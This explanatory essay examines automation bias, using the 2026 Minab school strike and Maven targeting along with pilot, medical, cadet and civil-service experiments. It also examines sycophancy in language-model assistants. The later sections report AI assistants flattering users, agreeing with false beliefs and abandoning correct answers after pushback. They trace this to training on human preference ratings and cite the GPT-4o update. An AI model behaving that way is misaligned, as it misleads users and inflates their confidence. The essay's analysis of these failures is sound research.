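The Vincennes and Patriot crews were judging objects in flight, but military staffs also plan attacks on buildings, using records that may be years old. The US military's main tool for this work is the Maven Smart System, supplied by the American software company Palantir. Maven combines data from many sources and uses image recognition to help identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that before 2026 an Army unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

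On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, reports that at least 157 people died, most of them children. Iranian officials said at least 175 died. US forces reportedly used Maven extensively in the war, in which they attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

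There is strong public evidence that the missiles were American. Bellingcat, a research group, located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school on the same day. Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

By June the Pentagon had not admitted causing civilian harm, according to Airwars, and had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that senior officials intended to hold back the internal findings until after the November elections. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November.

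Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials, who have fairly consistently cited outdated intelligence. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A source told Reuters (2026) that the target planners appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. Satellite images support this account. According to a New York Times analysis summarised in Samaa TV's *US probe finds targeting mistake behind Iran school strike*, the school had once belonged to the base, but between 2013 and 2016 it was separated from it, nearby watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened.

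A more serious allegation is that staff knew the intelligence was old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck it, although the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts about the problem. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school.

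### The dispute over AI's part

Officials have given conflicting accounts of AI's role in the strike on the Iranian school. In March, some told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike and that human error probably had, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school*. Semafor's sources said much the same in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But in September Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan (2026) summarises their account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline goes further than their account, because the officials named several causes and the Pentagon has published no finding.

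Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir responded that there was no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

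These accounts may be partly compatible. An analyst could have failed to update the record, Maven could have presented the site as a target because of that record, and an officer could have approved it without checking. To establish automation bias, investigators would need to show what Maven displayed, what contrary evidence the staff could see and how long they spent on the decision, but none of this is public.

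EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this does not rule out over-reliance on AI, since a person who approves a bad recommendation without checking it has still made the final decision.

Pentagon data published in 2024, which Air Force Times quotes, showed that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These general accuracy figures do not settle the matter either, because they are old and concern a different kind of mistake. At Minab, the missiles apparently hit the building that the planners had selected, but the planners were wrong about what the building was.

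A similar dispute surrounds Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected combatants in Gaza. Early reports said operators had only seconds to judge the targets it generated. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think this is probably incorrect. Citing later reporting, they write that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. Their account would shift responsibility from hurried operators who defer to the machine to commanders who decide in advance how much uncertainty to tolerate. If the commanders set the required confidence too low, the system could select many innocent people even if every operator followed the rules carefully.

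### Why later checks can miss a stale record

Like any bad input, a stale target record produces bad output, but it is harder to notice than an ordinary mistake because it was once correct. Suppose that in 2012 an analyst correctly lists a building as part of a naval base. A few years later the building becomes a school, and nobody changes the entry.

In 2026 a planner confirms that the coordinates match the building. A second officer looks at the image on file, which dates from 2012, when the building was still inside a military compound. A third checks for nearby schools and hospitals that the explosion might damage, and finds none listed. Each may feel more confident because the other two also approved the target, but all three relied on the same outdated information, so their approvals together are little more reliable than one.

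Semafor makes a similar point about Minab. Public information showed a school on the site, and recent satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only outdated information and did not compare old images with new ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

The same problem can continue after the attack. If analysts check only whether the missile hit the intended building, they will count the strike as a success. After a notable strike, they would normally also review all the relevant images and intelligence. In July, CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this wider review for Minab, according to a report republished by KEYT, a California television station.

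Faster planning makes old records more dangerous. Suppose one record in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian building as military. On average, a staff that attacks 10 targets a day will hit such a building once every 100 days, while a staff that attacks 1,000 a day will hit one every day. Even if the software is as accurate as the people it replaced, the staff has less time between attacks to discover the first mistake and look for others like it.

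If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, staff handling the Minab target had some warning that the information was old. They would then have accepted the system's target but ignored its alert to check it. "Over-reliance on AI" describes that behaviour poorly. Haste may explain it better, and alert fatigue is another possibility. If thousands of targets carried the same warning, it would have done little to help officers decide which ones to check first.

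Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. Such a check could catch a school missing from the military database, because the people who update public maps do not copy them from target lists. An AI that compared the record only with the images analysts had used to create it would find no conflict.

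## Experiments on pilots, doctors and cadets who received wrong advice

After a real accident, investigators often cannot tell what the operators could have checked. In an experiment, researchers decide when the machine gives wrong advice and can make sure that correct information is in view at the same time. They can also have people do the same task without the machine, to find out how many mistakes people make anyway.

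### Students in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, led the founding experiments on automation bias in the 1990s. In the best known, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), eighty students worked at a simplified flight simulator that NASA had developed. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges. If a gauge went into its red zone, they had 10 seconds to press the right button before it returned to normal.

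Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. There were 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake but that the gauges and the map were always right. Everything a student needed to catch the aid's mistakes was on the same screen.

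Skitka reported to NASA that students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, or 3 percent, while students with the aid missed 2.44 of them, or 41 percent. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The evidence on omission errors is stronger than the evidence on commission errors because both groups faced the same six events. Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, so their group has no rate to compare with the 65 percent.

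The students underestimated how often the aid announced events, putting it at about 81 percent on average when the actual figure was 94 percent. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. A second experiment, with 144 students, also tested several remedies. Its participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

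These results don't show whether the students looked at the gauges but believed the aid instead, or never looked. Skitka tried to find out by asking 70 other students to imagine flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reports a fire in the first engine, while the gauges show that the first engine is normal and the second is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of this story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

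Most of the students who imagined the flight chose whichever source was more reliable, and on average they showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had acted without checking, since students given both readings weighed them sensibly. This evidence is indirect because the students had no joystick to handle and no 10-second limit, and people may treat a percentage on paper differently from a flashing instruction.

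### Pilots and a false fire warning

Students in a laboratory have little at stake and no professional training, so the researchers also tested pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias* describes simulated flights in which pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays could make both kinds of error.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators would help them recognise a real engine fire. When the alerting system falsely reported a fire, nearly all of them still shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be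 safer to leave the engine running.

Shutting down an engine after a fire warning can be defended. On an aircraft with several engines, losing a healthy one may do much less harm than ignoring a real fire, and a pilot who stops to consult five indicators loses time. But the pilots described a safer course on the questionnaire and did not take it, which counts against this defence. They may have given the textbook answer on the questionnaire and had a different rule in mind when they flew.

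The fire trial had no comparison group of pilots without the alerting system. In a separate study mentioned in Aviation Today, 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

### Why people stop looking

Parasuraman and Manzey's attention account may explain both kinds of error. To a busy person, the task that a machine already handles seems to need the least attention, so they check the gauges less often. If the machine then fails to report a problem, nobody is watching the gauge that shows it. If the machine gives a wrong instruction, the person acts before seeing the reading that contradicts it. This would also explain why experts are susceptible, since they can't apply their skill to a reading they haven't seen.

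The simulator experiment partly fits this account, since the joystick task ran continuously and demanded more attention than anything else. But if the aid had freed the students' attention for the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the students without the aid, and they did not. They also reported making just as much effort. It is unclear how they used the attention they saved.

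Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that people can also show automation bias when they have only one task. Most of the single tasks in which they found it were diagnoses where the advice was hard to check. They concluded that the bias depends on the cognitive load of a decision, and that doing several tasks at once is only one source of that load. They also warned that the research was fragmented, and that few studies reported whether the difference from a control group was statistically significant.

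Attention may also explain their review's finding that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. When an aid sometimes performs badly, its users see errors that remind them to check it. In the students' simulator, a wrong instruction came about once every 11 minutes, which was often enough for an attentive person to notice. If the aid had been wrong once a month, its users would rarely have seen it make a mistake, and they would have checked hundreds of correct instructions for every error they caught.

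A reliable aid can still be safer than an unreliable one, even if its users catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose one aid is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and its wary users catch half of the mistakes. Another is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, and its trusting users catch none. The first group is left with 5 errors and the second with 2. The second group would do worse in any experiment that measured how often people follow wrong advice, even though it makes fewer mistakes at work.

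### Doctors and advice that is hard to check

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) report in *Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on healthcare, that most research on computer aids for doctors has found that they improve performance overall. They add that people often fail to recognise the new errors the aids can introduce. Both can happen in the same hospital, as they did with the students in the simulator.

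Doctors, unlike participants in the simulator, rarely have a gauge that is always right. To check a suggested diagnosis, a doctor may have to reread the patient's history, order another test or work through the case again. Lyell and Coiera call the difficulty of such checks verification complexity. When checking is this hard, an observer cannot easily tell a doctor who deferred to the machine from one who weighed its advice and found it convincing.

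Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms is an older example of a medical aid, and an invented case shows the difficulty. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is cancer. The software marks 90 percent of cancers and 20 percent of harmless shadows, and it has not marked this one. Out of 1,000 such shadows, 100 would be cancers, of which the software would leave 10 unmarked. The other 900 would be harmless, and it would leave 720 of those unmarked:

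10 / (10 + 720) ≈ 1.4%

The radiologist has good reason to worry less. If she dismisses the shadow and it turns out to be cancer, a researcher would record an omission error, even though she correctly applied Bayes' rule to the lack of an alert from the software. Alberdi et al. (2009) make a similar argument about alerting tools in general. They think people are too quick to blame complacency for such misses, which may often result from complex reasoning under uncertainty.

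But the radiologist's reasoning depends on the software being as good with faint shadows as with obvious ones. If it marks only 40 percent of faint cancers, it would leave 60 of the 100 unmarked:

60 / (60 + 720) ≈ 7.7%

The absence of a warning would then tell the radiologist very little. If she knew only the overall figure of 90 percent, she would be far too reassured, and looking harder at the image would not reveal her mistake. She would need to know how the software performs on similar cases.

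Both medical reviews came out before doctors could consult language models. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin observe that present-day AI errors are often plausible rather than obvious. Plausible errors take more work to check, so if Lyell and Coiera are right about mental load, doctors should be more likely to accept them. This prediction is based on experiments with older software, and the newer systems may also be right more often.

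### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Military officers who use AI to identify targets have to judge its advice quickly, often with incomplete information. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave a simple version of this task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds without time pressure, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied three things about the advice:

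- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained
- whether the recommendation was correct.

The main finding is that how often participants changed their answer after AI advice varied with their "AI background", a combined score for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate with a statistical model that people with the lowest scores changed their answer 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent as scores increased, then fell to 16 percent among those with the highest. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their interpretation, people who know nothing about AI tend to avoid it, those who know a little rely on it too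 much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

The data support the curve better than they support this interpretation. In the raw figures, people switched most often when their background score was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is close to the sample average, so the people who switched most were fairly typical participants. The estimate of 16 percent at the high end rests on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

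The study also counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a person who corrected a mistake after good advice raised the switching rate as much as one who gave up a correct answer. The switching rate alone is therefore not a reliable measure of over-reliance on advice or aversion to it.

Participants also did little better than chance in the five practice rounds, getting an average of 2.65 right, or 53 percent, when guessing would have given them about 50 percent. Someone who is nearly guessing has little to lose by accepting advice from an algorithm that has supposedly been tested extensively. Consistent with this, participants who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right.

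### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

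The study measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, when participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| | Young civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of rounds in which it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
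| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful measure of automation bias, because people can follow wrong advice only when they receive it. The second row gives lower figures because it apparently also includes the rounds with right advice, about half of the total. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. But the cadets' figure in the second row, 8.3 percent, represents only 20 decisions, and its margin of error runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

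The paper labels the last row algorithm aversion and concludes that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often. These figures are a doubtful measure of aversion, because if about half of the rounds had correct advice, a rate of 45 percent of all rounds would mean that people rejected it about nine times out of ten. The count much more likely includes people whose first answer was already correct, who agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The paper acknowledges that it cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

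The paper also gives two sets of overall switching rates without explaining the difference. The rates are 23 percent for civilians and 14 percent for cadets in its summary tables, but 11.6 and 6.5 percent in its text. The lower figures are about half the higher ones, possibly because they count only switches after wrong advice but divide them by all rounds with advice. Civilians switched about 1.6 times as often as cadets according to the tables and 1.8 times as often according to the text, so the main comparison does not depend on which set is right.

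The cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers told them the adviser had been tested extensively, and 4.6 percent when told it had not. Civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin interpret this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence. That seems fair, although the evidence in this experiment did not predict accuracy. The researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no better than the other.

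The researchers suggest that the cadets' training in AI and high-stakes decision-making explains the difference. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not assign anyone to training, and the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets attend an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, and the statistical model did not adjust for country. It did adjust for sex, which mattered because 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians.

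The surveys were also three years apart. The civilians took part in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, whereas by 2025 many cadets had probably seen a chatbot make a confident mistake. The researchers reply that the task had not changed and that most people still knew little about AI. But the cadets were more sceptical of AI's accuracy. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

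Skill may explain part of the gap. The civilians scored close to chance in practice, so they had less reason to defend their first answers. The groups still differed when the statistical model included practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of ability.

The result may not carry over to a command post, even if training explains it. The participants were cadets rather than serving officers, the task resembled a game, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Everyone gave an answer before seeing any advice, while an officer may see the machine's answer first. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

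### When following the aid is reasonable

All these experiments face the objection that it is sensible to follow a machine that is usually right. If researchers plant errors in its advice, people who rely on it will make mistakes, but this alone does not show that they would be better off relying on it less.

Skitka's report has enough data to test the objection on the students in the simulator. The table gives the average number of events that each group handled correctly. The report's totals imply the 6.0 in the last column, since students without the aid received no wrong instructions.

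| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped the students with about 11 events and hurt them on about 6, so they did better with it overall. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed, not of the session as a whole.

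This benefit depends on how often the aid fails. The students gained about 0.13 correct responses for each event on which the aid was right and lost about 0.52 for each one on which it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, they would have done better without it once it failed on more than about 20 events in 100. In practice they would probably have become more careful as they noticed more failures, so the true figure may be higher.

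The benefit also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If each error that the aid caused did twice as much harm as each error it prevented, the 6 lost events would outweigh the 11 gained, and the aid would be harmful on balance. This may be the case when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine or an officer approves an attack on a school.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that the students should have ignored the aid. It does not excuse their errors, because they could have used the aid and also checked the gauges. If they had kept the aid's benefit on the 88 ordinary events and matched the other group on the remaining 12, they would have handled about 95 events correctly. They also knew that the gauges were always right and thought the aid was wrong nearly one time in five, so it was unreasonable to follow the aid when the gauges contradicted it, unless checking them would have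 taken too much attention away from the joystick.

Checking is more costly in medicine, where a doctor may have to choose between following the aid and working through the case alone. Suppose that a doctor misdiagnoses 8 percent of ordinary cases and 20 percent of unusual ones. An aid misdiagnoses only 2 percent of ordinary cases but 50 percent of unusual ones, because its designers had few examples of them. The number of errors in 1,000 cases then depends on the hospital:

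| Hospital | Ordinary cases | Unusual cases | Errors by the doctor alone | Errors if she always follows the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 900 | 100 | 72 + 20 = 92 | 18 + 50 = 68 |
| Specialist | 500 | 500 | 40 + 100 = 140 | 10 + 250 = 260 |

At the general hospital, always following the aid prevents about a quarter of her errors. She could reduce them further, to 38, by following it only in ordinary cases, but she would have to recognise the unusual ones. If she moved to the specialist hospital and kept following the aid because it had helped her before, she would make nearly twice as many errors as she would on her own.

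## Advice that agrees with its user: officials and language-model assistants

In the experiments on pilots and cadets, participants had no personal reason to prefer one answer to another. An official deciding about a job or a benefit claim may already have an opinion about the person involved, and that opinion can affect which advice the official accepts. With a language-model assistant, the user's opinion can also change the advice itself.

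### Dutch decisions about teachers

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked participants to act as board members of an imaginary Dutch high school. Three teachers were finishing a trial year, and each participant had to choose one whose contract the school would not renew. The task drew partly on the case of an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score, despite a good record.

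Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 percent accurate.

The scores and written evaluations always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score had a good or mixed written evaluation, while a colleague had the bad one. Anyone who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score was therefore following the score over the written evaluations.

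| Participants | Date | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences among the citizens could easily be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants. In every group, more than three-quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

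These results are evidence against the claim that people simply defer to machines. But the studies compared an algorithm with a human expert, so they would not show whether someone relied too much on both. They also had no group without a score, so it is unclear how many people would have dismissed the same teacher anyway.

Checking was also easy, because both kinds of evidence were in one small table and participants had no other task to attend to. In this respect they were more like Skitka's students who imagined an engine fire than those who used the simulator. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc add that their participants had little experience with such algorithms, and that officials might defer more after working for years with an algorithm that performed well.

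### When the score matched a stereotype

The March 2020 study also tested selective adherence. The teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and the surname El Amrani for others. El Amrani is common among Dutch citizens of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent dismissed her when she had the Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6 percent when she had a Dutch one.

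This is fairly weak evidence, since the gap is about 14 decisions. The gap is statistically significant on the one-sided test that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report for their prediction (p = 0.042), but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). It also shrank to 9.5 percent against 7 percent when they excluded people who had not read the task properly.

Because they found no significant difference between the two kinds of advice, they conclude that selective adherence occurred with both. But most of the gap between the dismissal rates for the two teachers came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores. In that group, 12.9 percent dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 6.2 percent the one with the Dutch name, compared with 11.6 and 10.6 percent among those who thought an algorithm had produced the scores. The study was too small to establish whether the two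 groups differed, so how much participants selectively adhered to the algorithm's advice remains uncertain.

The civil servants showed the opposite pattern. They dismissed the low-scoring teacher 5.0 percent of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3 percent when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to the childcare benefits scandal, which had brought down the Dutch government a month before the survey. The tax authority had used an algorithm to select benefit claims for investigation, with nationality as one of its criteria. Officials checked the selected claims by hand but still wrongly accused many families of fraud, and families of foreign descent suffered most.

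About a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm about as often as the consultants, which supports the explanation. But the civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially since they belonged to a government-run survey panel. No civil servants took part before the scandal, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of their training or their wish to appear unprejudiced.

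Earlier American research found patterns similar to those among the Dutch citizens. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a study of Kentucky courts after a 2011 reform required judges to consider risk scores before deciding whether to release defendants awaiting trial. Judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants. In experiments by Green and Chen, members of the public followed an algorithm more when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one. Unlike the experiments, the Kentucky study covered real decisions, but the defendants may have differed in ways the scores did not capture.

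### How a language model learns to agree

An official who ignores an unwelcome score leaves a record that a colleague can question, but a sycophantic language model may never give unwelcome advice, in which case there would be no such record.

One cause is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then adjust the assistant to produce answers that score highly. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if people's choices favour answers that accept the user's premise, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly in itself. Further training the assistant on these scores can then make it more likely to agree with false premises.

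An invented example shows how a slight preference can have a large effect. In a common version of this training, a setting called β limits how far the assistant can move from its original behaviour, and a smaller β allows a bigger change. If training reaches its optimum:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (odds that people prefer agreement)^(1/β)

Suppose users state a false belief, and the assistant is at first equally likely to agree with them or correct them. People prefer the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time, or at odds of 55 to 45. If β is 0.1, the new odds of agreeing are (55/45)^10, or about 7.4 to 1, so the assistant agrees 88 percent of the time. If β is 0.05, it agrees 98 percent of the time.

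It is uncertain how often people prefer answers that validate them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average than the alternatives. Ties were common, and people often favoured validation most strongly where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree therefore seems to depend on the subject and on how developers collect the choices. Training can still amplify that pressure for any kind of question where it exists.

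OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened its main reward signal. Some testers had sensed that the model was slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI released it because trial users had rated it well.

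### How a leading question changes the answer

Each piece of a language model's answer depends on all the text before it, including any opinion the user has expressed. Suppose an analyst asks an assistant what could explain troop movements near a border. It might list an exercise, a routine rotation and preparations for an attack. If the analyst instead writes, "I think these movements mean an attack is coming," the assistant is more likely to develop that idea and may mention the exercise only as a brief caveat. If he then asks for the strongest signs of an attack, the facts he receives may all be true and together still mislead him, as the KGB's reports from London did.

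*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) measured how language models respond when users state an opinion without arguing for it. The models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7 percent of the time on average, with a range from 46.6 to 95.1 percent.

A model should sometimes change its answer when a user disagrees, because the user may have information the model lacks. If the models had been treating users' opinions as evidence, they should have given more weight to experts than to beginners, but describing the user as a beginner or as advanced made almost no difference.

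How users phrase a prompt and the reasons they give also affect how readily a model agrees with them. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and more so when users spoke in the first person. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models wrong suggestions with three kinds of justification, which lowered average performance by 7, 11 and 34 percent. Some of the best-performing models were highly vulnerable to misleading arguments written by another model, so more capable assistants are not necessarily harder to mislead.

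*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy in 58.2 percent of cases across medical and mathematical questions. More worryingly, models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7 percent of cases after users disagreed. These tests measured only the models' answers, so they do not show how often a doctor would have acted on the wrong answer.

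### Why agreeable evidence makes people more confident

Batista and Griffiths argue that a sycophantic assistant can mislead even a perfectly rational user who has no confirmation bias. To test this, they showed 557 participants the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and an AI assistant showed them more sequences.

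Suppose a participant is undecided between two rules, "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers", and the assistant shows her 8-10-12. If it had picked at random from the sequences the true rule allows, and only one even sequence in 100 rises by two, she should multiply the odds of the narrower rule by 100. But an assistant that picks sequences to fit her guess would show her 8-10-12 under either rule, so the correct multiplier is 1. If she treated two such sequences as random picks, she would put the odds at 10,000 to 1 without having learned anything. An official makes the same mistake if he trusts an alarm from collectors who report signs of war in quiet and dangerous times alike.

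The results depended heavily on how the assistant chose its sequences:

| Assistant's behaviour | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Chose sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 11.8% |
| Chose sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% |

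The ordinary model also raised participants' confidence about as much as models instructed to be sycophantic did. It may have chosen some sequences as familiar continuations of 2-4-6 rather than to follow the participant's guess, but they would affect the participant in much the same way.

Contradicting users helped them less than showing them random evidence. What an assistant shows still depends on the user's guess if it always disagrees. For a user trying to find the truth, evidence selected without knowledge of the guess may be more useful than an assistant that disagrees.

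### Effects on judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The models also sided with the user in 51 percent of disputes where members of an online forum had agreed that the user was in the wrong.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those with a sycophantic assistant rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" than those with a critical one, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the assistant more and were more inclined to use it again. In a related experiment, sycophantic advice affected people's judgements similarly whether they believed it came from an AI or a person.

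Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, obtained a more reassuring result. Their 1,500 participants stated their initial leanings on decisions about investments, charitable giving, public policy and other matters, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it moved people, on average, away from their initial leanings and narrowed the gap between opposing groups by a modest 0.22 standard deviations.

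The chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, although 82.3 percent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would push people further in the direction they already favoured. This was probably because even a flattering answer contained facts and objections that users had not considered. Users also became somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Sycophancy still weakened the shift in views, because a version with stronger instructions to agree moved people less.

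The two studies are compatible because a sycophantic assistant can be worse than a critical one and still be better than none. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with a critical one and had no neutral group, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic assistant with no assistant.

The two studies also differed in how much of the user's pride was at stake. People have little reason to defend an investment preference they have just formed, but much more reason to defend their side of a quarrel with a friend. A minister who has spent years warning of an attack is probably closer to the second case. Neither study tested ministers, intelligence analysts or military officers, so this is a guess about how the findings would apply to them.

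### Rulers who see their own beliefs in the data

Political leaders can receive agreeable advice without asking a leading question, because their power affects what others report. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI could make this worse for authoritarian rulers. They were responding in part to the historian Yuval Harari's argument that AI would favour tyranny by making it an advantage to gather all information in one place.

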